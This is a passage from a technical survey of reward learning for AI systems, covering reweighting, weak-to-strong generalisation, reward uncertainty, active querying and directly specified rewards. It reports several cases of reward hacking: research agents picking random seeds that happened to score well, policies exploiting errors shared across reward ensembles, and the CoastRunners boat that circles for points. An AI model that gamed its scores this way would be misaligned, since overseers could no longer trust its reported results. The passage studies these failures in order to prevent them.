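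Their remedy is to refit the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. For answers A and B to prompt x, the weight is

[ π(A | x) × π(B | x) ] / [ π₀(A | x) × π₀(B | x) ]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the comparison counts six times. The developers alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model. After each refit, they also measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, since the reward model should now be most accurate there.

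They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The table shows how often that model rated the policy's answers above reference answers after standard training and after three stages of the new method.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
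| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. The gains are large on summaries and modest on the chatbot task. Refitting takes little time compared with collecting labels, since three stages took 653 minutes and standard training took 549. In a longer test, the benefit levelled off after four or five stages.

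It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights. In a separate single-run comparison, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, with the original reward model frozen, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving the reference point, which lets the policy move further in steps.

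Raw weights vary so much between whole answers that a few comparisons can dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which made them almost equal. Suppose two answers contain 100 tokens in total, and the current policy is 10% more likely to produce each token. The raw weight is about 14,000, but the adjusted weight is only about 1.01. Refitting the reward model with equal weights would show whether such small differences matter, but they did not include that test in their ablation experiments.

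The method also requires the probability that the original policy gave to each answer, which developers may not have for comparisons from other sources. And it can only reweight existing comparisons. In the feeding example, both candidate rewards fit every recorded clip, regardless of the weights.

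## Using a reward model on tasks that nobody has labelled

Reweighting old comparisons helps only if some of them resemble the new behaviour. Often none do, because the task has changed. For example, a robot that learned to pack paintbrushes might have to decide what to do with modelling clay, or a chatbot might have to write a proof that its raters cannot follow. Developers then have to rely on the reward model for the new task or find labels that don't come from people.

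### A small model teaches a large one

To study work that is too hard for people to judge, researchers use a small model in their place. This *teacher* labels data for a larger *student*, and the researchers check whether the student outperforms its teacher, a result called weak-to-strong generalisation. Most such tests use new examples from the dataset that both models trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested students on other datasets that concern the same quality.

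They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained a teacher with one to two billion parameters on half of a dataset, using its original labels. The teacher then labelled the other half with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that answer A is better, and a student with 8 billion parameters learned to reproduce them. The researchers compared the two models in three ways:

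in-domain gain = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on the dataset used in training

transfer gain = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on another dataset

net transfer = transfer gain − any in-domain loss

The last measure penalises a student that improves elsewhere by getting worse at its original task. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly after training on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. The other dataset, Anthropic Helpful, also covers helpfulness.

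| Trained on HelpSteer3 | Llama, HelpSteer3 | Llama, Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Qwen, Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.0 | 53.0 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Standard student | 75.7 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 59.4 |
| Student with principle-based labels | 58.4 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| Anchored student | 77.6 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 56.8 |
| Large model with original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 79.2 | 58.4 |

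The standard Llama student gains 1.7 points in-domain and 1.5 on transfer, but it is still barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. To produce the principle-based labels, the large model writes reasons based on general principles, and the teacher then chooses the label. With these labels, the Llama student gains 10 points on Anthropic Helpful but loses 15.7 on HelpSteer3, for a net transfer of −5.7.

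The teacher's mistakes explain only a small part of the poor transfer. A large Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels ranks 72.6% of that dataset's pairs correctly, while one trained on HelpSteer3's original labels ranks 61.0% of them correctly. Across all 24 transfers, the standard student was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on the target dataset. With the source dataset's original labels, the gap would still have been 5.2 points. On the datasets they had trained on, standard students were only 1.0 point less accurate than a large model trained on the original labels.

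Some of this difference may have causes other than misgeneralisation. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56. The judgements were also collected differently, and those in a third helpfulness dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4. If the judges had different ideas of helpfulness, no single reward model could agree with all of them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot separate these causes.

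Standard students still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers, by an average of 2.4 points over all 24. By contrast, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their teachers after a shift in image classification, text classification and preference learning. Their remedy uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. It outperformed other methods by more than 30% on shifted data.

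### Staying close to the pretrained model

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, called anchoring, compares the student's final-layer activations on each answer with those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and penalises the difference:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared difference in activations

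The weight λ is 0.0001. A weight 100 times larger kept the representations closer to the originals but gave worse results, so some change in the representations is useful.

With Llama and HelpSteer3, anchoring raised the transfer gain from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic Helpful and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. Stopping training early gave a gain of only 3.8 points on Anthropic Helpful. Penalising changes to the network's weights, instead of its activations, gave 4.2 points on Anthropic Helpful but 9.0 on UltraFeedback, where it beat anchoring. In a practical test, the anchored reward model picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the standard student.

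Anchoring failed when the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The student scored 2.6 points below its teacher, and changing the penalty strength or the layer did not help. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the small teacher, so better labels for the same data would not have solved the problem. But the student with principle-based labels reached 67.6%, which suggests that the large model could have judged these answers better than it did after training on HelpSteer3.

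On average, anchoring reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. It cut the part due to the teacher's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, so repairing those labels further would help little. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the difference between the datasets.

Better ways of using a weak teacher's labels may still help where its mistakes matter more. *Trust Functions* (2026) selects labels using the network's internal activations, because confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training under distribution shift. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. On a test that included unfamiliar chat datasets, the best method tuned by people closed 23% of the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on correct labels. The agents closed 97% of the gap in five days for about $18,000, according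 to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, and the researchers found them picking random seeds that happened to score well. Of two methods tried on new subjects, one worked for both mathematics and code, and the other failed on code. A third method, applied to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The pretrained model's own preferences between those answers were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers tried only one simple way of eliciting them.

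### The implicit reward and new wording

A policy trained with direct preference optimisation can also score new answers, because it defines an implicit reward. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared this implicit reward with explicit reward models trained on the same comparisons. The two were equally accurate on data like the training data. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

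The difference affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new answers for two more rounds of direct preference optimisation. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the result depends on what changes. The team trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six language models.

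| Test | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. If training changes only that final computation, one comparison changes the score of a new answer by

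a positive number × h(new) · [ h(preferred) − h(rejected) ]

where h is the internal representation and the dot measures how closely two representations align. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the lesson carries over to different wording.

The implicit reward depends on the probability of each word. Suppose training makes "I agree" more likely as the opening of an answer. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, other openings become less likely, including "That's my view too". Training can therefore lower the reward of an answer that means the same as the preferred one.

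Razin and colleagues demonstrated this by training reward models on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer agreement and ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Another explanation is that the implicit reward is harder to learn, because its network must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting each of a set of connected points once and returning to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, even though its network could not produce any.

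The advantage of explicit models on new wording does not reliably extend to new subjects. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on code and general chat, both kinds of reward scored close to chance, at 50.5% and 51.7%. They do not know why the implicit reward did better in the opposite direction.

### Putting the intention into words

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and translates the new situation into one the reward was trained on. The robot learns from demonstrations, such as a person packing a paintbrush into a bag. The language model GPT-4o compares the demonstrations with movements the person did not prefer, and describes the difference as an intention, such as "pack art supplies".

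When the robot encounters a new object, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to the intention. The system treats a relevant object as if it were the training object with the same role, and an irrelevant one as a distraction. Modelling clay therefore gets the reward that the robot learned for a paintbrush, but a toothbrush does not, despite its similar shape and name.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects, measuring how often the reward picked the movement a person would prefer. Their method improved on the next-best one by about 7% at placing a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by about 20% at packing a bag and filling a drawer. The alternatives matched objects by appearance or by description, or used the same language model without a stated intention. On a physical robot arm, the method correctly favoured packing modelling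 clay with art supplies and storing a phone with valuables.

The plant-watering robot lacked this kind of outside knowledge when it encountered a cactus. But the demonstrations can still support more than one intention. A paintbrush fits both "set aside painting supplies" and "pack art supplies", but only the second includes clay. The language model may choose the wrong level of generality, and the system does not yet measure its confidence or ask the person when that confidence is low. The experiments also gave the system clean descriptions of every object, which a robot in a home would have to work out from its cameras.

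### Do labels only point to what the model already knows?

GIFT works because the language model already has a concept of art supplies. On the optimistic view of reward models, pretraining similarly gives the network broad concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and a few labels only have to indicate which one people mean. The reward should then carry over to new tasks because the concept does.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a stronger version, with no outside labels at all. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels with a high value of

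α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability measures how well the pretrained model can infer each label from all the others, which favours labels that follow a single concept. The second term counts contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to a sum as correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the total, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

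Models trained on these labels matched models trained on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematics. They beat models trained on labels from single human annotators at judging which answer was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues also used the method to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. The scores came from a production reward model, so they do not show which assistant people would prefer.

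The method did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in how the model judged poems pointed to that rule. Coherent labels can reveal a concept the model already uses to judge the task, but not an unusual preference that nobody has specified.

Narrow training can also stop a reward model from using knowledge it has. Puri and Prakash trained reward models to prefer harmful medical or financial advice, then measured the angle between the models' representations of sound and harmful answers. A smaller angle means the representations are more alike. In the Llama-based model, the angle at the last token, from which the model computes its score, fell from 27.6 degrees to about 3.5. Harmless training on politeness reduced it almost as much, to 4.0 degrees, but only training on the harmful labels also rotated the representations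 so that harmful answers scored higher.

The angle changed by at most 8.5 degrees when averaged over all the tokens in an answer. The network may therefore still distinguish sound advice from harmful advice, while the part that determines the score barely does. If so, "erosion" is too strong, and a small amount of broader training might restore the distinction. Puri and Prakash did not test this.

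The optimistic view therefore seems right about what pretrained models contain, but ordinary fine-tuning may not preserve access to it. The success of anchoring and the principle-based student's high score on Anthropic Helpful both support this reading. But the failed Qwen transfer shows that staying close to the pretrained model is not always enough.

### Labels from AI where people are absent

AI labels can cover subjects for which developers have no human raters, and they can be more accurate than human labels. Five human annotators correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 60% of the time, while Wen and colleagues' label-free method reached 80%. The researchers could check these answers because the bloggers had stated their gender, but many tasks beyond human judgement have no such record.

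Another use is scoring individual steps of reasoning, which usually require experts to label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to do this without human labels or checked final answers. The model may find errors less accurately than the best models trained on expert labels, but it is competitive with them when selecting answers or supplying a reward for training. Its performance in these uses matters more here than its accuracy at finding errors, because a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the resulting policy.

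An AI labeller also passes on its own preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges, and found that they preferred answers with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. On vague answers and jargon, their preferences were miscalibrated against people's more than half the time. The paper traces such biases to reward models' training data. Adding examples designed to counter the biases reduced average miscalibration by only 6.9%.

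Collecting more labels from the same AI model does not remove its bias, and the same is true of human raters. Checking the labels with a second model helps only if that model makes different mistakes, which is doubtful when both have learned from similar data. An AI labeller also has the same problem as human raters who see only part of the outcome, unless it has evidence that they lacked.

Human judgements are therefore most valuable where they can reveal a difference between the AI's concept and people's. For the poems, a few comparisons chosen by someone who likes the sun would provide information that no amount of AI labelling could. For a proof that people cannot follow, developers need another way to check the result.

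## Reward uncertainty and cautious behaviour

Even when nobody can check a result, a system could estimate how wrong its reward model might be, then avoid behaviour whose reward is uncertain or ask people about it. An ordinary reward model doesn't provide this estimate, because it outputs a single number whether or not an answer resembles its training data.

### Ignorance and disagreement

If 1,000 people compare two answers and 500 choose each, the share who prefer either one is close to 50%, and further comparisons will hardly change that estimate. If only two people compare them and choose differently, the best estimate is also 50%, but the true share could be almost anything. Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove *epistemic*, and uncertainty due to noise or real disagreement *aleatoric*. A Bradley–Terry reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

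*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring epistemic uncertainty, describes reward models that give each answer a range of scores. If answer A's reward is between 1.5 and 2.5 and answer B's is between 0.5 and 1.5, the gap is between 0 and 2, so the probability that a person prefers A is between 50% and 88%. More comparisons might narrow this to about 73%, but people would still choose B about 27% of the time, however much data the developers collected.

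If a reward model is uncertain because it lacks data, developers can collect more labels or make the system more cautious, but if it is uncertain because people disagree, they have to decide whose preferences should count. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the reward when either kind of uncertainty is present, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking on simple decision and control tasks. On contested subjects, though, this discount could penalise an answer merely because people disagree about it, even when the disagreement is well measured.

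### Three reward models and two answers

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of reward models on the same feedback, as was done for the cautious plant-watering policy. If the models' scores for the same behaviour vary widely, that is a sign that the feedback did not determine its reward.

Suppose three reward models score a familiar kind of answer, A, and an unusual one, B.

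| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A policy trained on model 1, model 2 or the average would learn to give B, but one trained with either of the cautious rules in the last two rows would learn to give A.

This works only if the models share a zero point. Comparisons determine only the difference between scores for the same prompt, so both of model 3's scores could be 10 points higher and fit the data equally well. Its low score for B would then never be the lowest among the models. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

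Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious score = −β log( average of exp[−r/β] )

Here r is each model's score and β sets the degree of caution, with smaller values being more cautious. The formula describes an imaginary opponent who shifts weight towards the lower scores but incurs a penalty, proportional to β, for each shift. The result approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero, and the average score as β becomes so large that the opponent can shift almost no weight. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the average approximates this result, and is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

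The approximation can be far too cautious. With β at 0.1, the full formula gives B a score of 1.1, slightly above its lowest score. The variance rule gives it −12, although no model scored it below 1. Hahami and colleagues point out this fault but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

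### Equally accurate models that diverge

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much reward models fine-tuned on the same data differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they were trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each language model five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

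On held-out data the 25 models were nearly equal. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, ranked 71.4% of summary comparisons correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model picked the best of several new answers, models from other pretraining runs scored its choices much lower than it did. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from 16 answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further, especially with a weak KL penalty. This is called *underspecification*, which means that the training data and the usual tests do not determine how the model behaves elsewhere.

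In an earlier workshop paper, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment* (2023), Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring answer is enough to favour answers on which reward models disagree, even without a long training run.

Ensembles of the largest reward models picked better summaries than a single model did, as measured by an even larger reward model. When a single model picked the summary, the larger model scored it above one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the scores of five models that shared a pretraining run were averaged, and to 90% when the five came from different runs. Simple averaging usually did as well as more cautious ways of combining the scores, and taking the lowest score was generally worse.

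The bigger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it probably shared some of the same errors. Evaluating the policies with a separate language model after reinforcement learning revealed more reward hacking, though ensembles still did better than single models.

### Errors that every model shares

All five members of an ensemble shared some faults. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

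An ensemble cannot detect errors that all its models share, because it measures only how the models differ. Suppose an answer written as a list deserves a score of 2, but every model adds about 2 points for the list format, giving scores of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. Even the lowest score is 1.9 too high, and the variance is almost zero. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can shift toward answers unlike the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

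*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble removes only the errors that differ between them. As the ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average reward approaches that of an infinitely large ensemble. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models, so using twenty models instead of five would halve it. If the models share a bias, the policy converges to one trained on the biased reward.

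The theorem gives the rate but little idea of how many models are enough, because its bound includes a constant that can reach 5 billion when scores lie between −1 and 1 and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1.

Reward models built from different pretraining runs are less likely to share errors, but pretraining several models takes a lot of compute. Methods that need less compute put several small scoring networks on top of one language model, or estimate the uncertainty of a single scoring layer. *RewardUQ* found that none of these was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept the language model fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* did not train policies, so it does not show which method best prevents reward hacking.

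### Pessimistic estimation

A single reward model can also be cautious if it records which answers its comparisons covered. Suppose a familiar answer is truly 1 point better than a rare one, and people have compared the two only once. The rare answer had a 27% chance of winning. If it won, it has no losses to lower its score, so the best-fitting reward puts it as far above the familiar answer as the model allows, and even a million comparisons of other answers would not correct this.

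Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this kind of failure can persist. In their example with four possible actions, a policy that maximises the plain estimate falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic policy's shortfall in the same example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

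The pessimistic method considers every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well and judges each policy by the one least favourable to it. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this amounts to

pessimistic value = estimated value − m × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where v is the average of the features in the policy's answers, measured from a reference point, and Σ summarises the differences in features that people have compared. The square root is large when the policy relies on features that the comparisons rarely tested. The multiplier m shrinks as data accumulate.

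In the simplest case, the deduction from an answer's estimated reward depends only on how many times people have compared that answer with others. If the deduction is 3 divided by the square root of that number, a familiar answer with an estimate of 1 and 900 comparisons keeps a value of 0.9. A rare answer with an estimate of 3, based on a single comparison that it won by luck, drops to 0.

The guarantee requires the comparisons to give good coverage of what the best policy does, but not of everything a bad policy might do. Simply maximising the learned reward requires full coverage, which is a much stronger condition. If the comparisons cover the best policy's features half as well, so that the square root doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on this in general by more than a constant factor.

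Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that the features are known and that some weighted sum of them gives the true reward. In a neural network, the features themselves may be wrong, and the formula cannot be used directly. They suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy serves as a rough substitute.

### What caution costs

This method penalises rare answers whether they are good or bad. If nobody has compared the best behaviour, a pessimistic policy will usually choose the best well-covered alternative. The method guarantees only that the policy will do about as well as the best policy that the data support.

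In the three-model example, a cautious system that gives A loses 2 points if B is worth 4 and gains 1 point if B is worth 1. If each model is equally likely to be right, B is worth 3 on average, so caution loses an average of 1 point. Caution makes sense only if high scores on unusual answers are more likely to be wrong than the split between models suggests. Optimisation tends to make that true, because it selects for overrated answers. A system that chooses between two answers once has much less reason to be cautious than one that trains on millions of scores.

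Caution is easier to justify when familiar behaviour is good enough and a mistake would be serious. It is harder to justify for a system meant to find better treatments or proofs than people already know, because most of the value lies in unfamiliar answers.

### Choosing what to ask

A system that can ask people for feedback does not have to give up unfamiliar behaviour, because it can show them the pairs of clips on which its reward models disagree. If a share p of the models prefers one clip in a pair, a simple measure of disagreement is p(1 − p), which is greatest for an even split and zero when all the models agree.

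The measure *information gain* also distinguishes ignorance from noise. If every model predicts that people are evenly split between the two options in a pair, the expected gain from another label is zero, because neither answer would favour one model over another. If half the models give the first option a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%, one label yields about 0.7 bits on average, because either answer is strong evidence against half the models.

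The evidence that such questions beat random ones is mixed, as it already was when Christiano and colleagues tried them in 2017.

| Study | Task | Result of choosing questions |
|---|---|---|
| *B-Pref* | Simulated control | Better than random |
| Gleave and Irving | Summaries | No significant gain |
| *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* | Steps of reasoning | Better than random |
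| Oh and colleagues | Chatbot training | No significant gain |
| *Subspace Inference* | Preference learning | Better with ensembles, not with dropout |

*B-Pref* (2021) found that asking about uncertain pairs worked best, while choosing pairs for variety was no better than choosing at random. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and labelled the one that seemed most informative. None of their three selection methods was significantly better than random, and they suspected that their models were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that selected data worked better than the same amount of random data. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), selection helped with ensembles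 but failed with dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network. The paper's own method only matched random choice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its selection method produced reward models that were better at picking the best of eight chatbot answers.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared selected preference pairs with random ones, collecting new labels throughout direct preference optimisation of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method selected prompts for the policy's uncertainty and pairs for a large gap in implicit reward, so the study does not directly test disagreement between reward models. Selection took about 20 times as long per cycle as random sampling and did not meaningfully increase how often judges preferred the answers, but it did prevent some collapses. When one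 small model was trained to be harmless on random pairs, its scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge, because some runs went badly wrong. The scores barely changed when it was trained on selected pairs.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that choosing pairs deliberately helps more when useful pairs are rare. A small random batch will probably miss an error that few pairs expose, but if half the pairs expose it, random selection works almost as well. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that a policy's own recent answers are already informative enough. Disagreement between models also cannot identify a useful pair when every model makes the same mistake.

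### Benchmarks that a trivial reward can pass

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared ways of choosing which questions to ask when all the behaviour has already been recorded. A simulated judge answered the questions, and the robot then learned from the recordings and the reward inferred from those answers. In the table, a score of 100 matches training on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

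| Task | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

They write in their discussion that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on all five tasks, but in these figures it did so on only four. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

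They had chosen these five tasks from 17 because the others hardly tested the reward. As a check, they replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or with the overall average. On medium-quality HalfCheetah recordings, training with the true reward scored 4,096 points and training with the constant average scored 3,984, while a random policy scored −286. The constant reward therefore achieved 97% of the true reward's improvement over the random policy, although it contained no information. On some tasks, training with an uninformative reward scored higher than training with the true one.

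This happens because offline learning methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. With zero reward everywhere, the method used imitates the recordings, which works well if the recordings are good. A policy can therefore score well on such a benchmark even if the reward model has learned nothing. The benchmark is especially unsuitable for detecting reward misgeneralisation, because the policy rarely reaches the unfamiliar situations where the reward would be wrong. Training a control policy on a constant reward would reveal the problem.

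On tasks that did depend on the reward, a few well-chosen questions produced new behaviour. In one set of recordings, a simulated cart with a pole attached moved at random, and the pole swung anticlockwise with the cart in view for an average of 72 out of 200 steps. After learning from preferences, the policy did this for 190 steps.

### Searching for a reward model's errors

Developers can also search for a reward model's errors directly. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model's own scores to find answers that it scores wrongly. The search begins with a policy that has learned to write good answers. At each step, the policy proposes the most likely next tokens, and the search picks one that gives the partial answer a low score while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with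 high scores, the method uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and searches for high scores instead.

They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, since earlier work suggests these have the most influence. They keep a new answer only if the reward model ranks it on the wrong side of the original pair, then add the corrected pair to the data and retrain. On two safety datasets, the new reward models were on average less easily misled by padding, repetition, capital letters and misspelt harmful words, and no less accurate on ordinary comparisons.

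Unlike an ensemble, this search could find an error that every reward model shares, provided the labels come from a source without that error. In their experiments, Pathmanathan and Huang labelled the answers by assuming that the first policy writes good ones and the reversed policy writes bad ones. Both policies learned from the original data, so a bias in that data could pass into the corrections. They suggest having people label the discovered answers instead. The method's advantage over simpler searches was also clearest for good answers with low scores, whereas reward hacking exploits bad answers with high scores.

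## Reward functions specified directly

Developers can sometimes write the reward themselves, as a formula, a program or a test, instead of fitting a reward model. No network then has to extrapolate from a few judgements, but the developers can still get the reward wrong.

### What people write

The simplest directly specified reward is a formula, such as the Hopper's speed to the right or the thermostat's two-degree rule. A game score is similar, except that the game's designers wrote it for players. A reward can also come from a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. This is called a *verifiable reward*, and training with it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

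In fields such as law and finance, where no program can check the answer, developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, liken the criteria to a set of unit tests. But people specify only part of this reward. They choose the criteria, while the judge's training determines how it applies them to an unfamiliar answer.

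Direct specification is most attractive where no person is watching. In the Atari experiments, people judged only a tiny part of the play, whereas a game score covers all of it. In the half-monitored room, a written rule that gave a point for watering anything dry would have worked on both sides from the start, but it would also have rewarded watering a dry cactus unless its author had thought to exclude cacti.

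### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

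The score worked exactly as written, and nobody had fitted it to feedback, so this was not reward misgeneralisation. The people who adopted it had misjudged which behaviour would earn the most. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, which rewards an agent on the way to its goal to make learning easier. Potential-based shaping would have given no net reward for going in circles, but targets that reappear give new points on every lap. If the whole course were worth 60 points and a lap of the lagoon 3, circling would earn more than finishing from the twenty-first lap onwards.

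OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. It also considered inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games, but warned that this could go wrong too. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in those games, the inferred reward might also penalise it only lightly in a setting where it was dangerous.

### A written reward as evidence

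A written reward can also work in every situation its author considered and fail in a new one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She rewards the robot for speed and for choosing dirt over grass. She doesn't expect lava, so she leaves it out of the reward. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives straight through it.

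They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the environments she had in mind. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in those environments )

A larger β represents a more reliable designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one.

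Suppose Alice could write either of two rewards. In her test area, one keeps the robot off the grass and the other takes it over three squares of grass. If each square of grass truly loses the robot 1 point and β is 1, the probability that she writes the reward that avoids grass is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. If each square instead gained it 1 point, the probability would be only about 5%. When the robot sees that she wrote this reward, it therefore multiplies the odds that she dislikes grass by about 20 and becomes fairly sure about grass. Neither reward takes the robot over lava, because the area has none, so the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was before.

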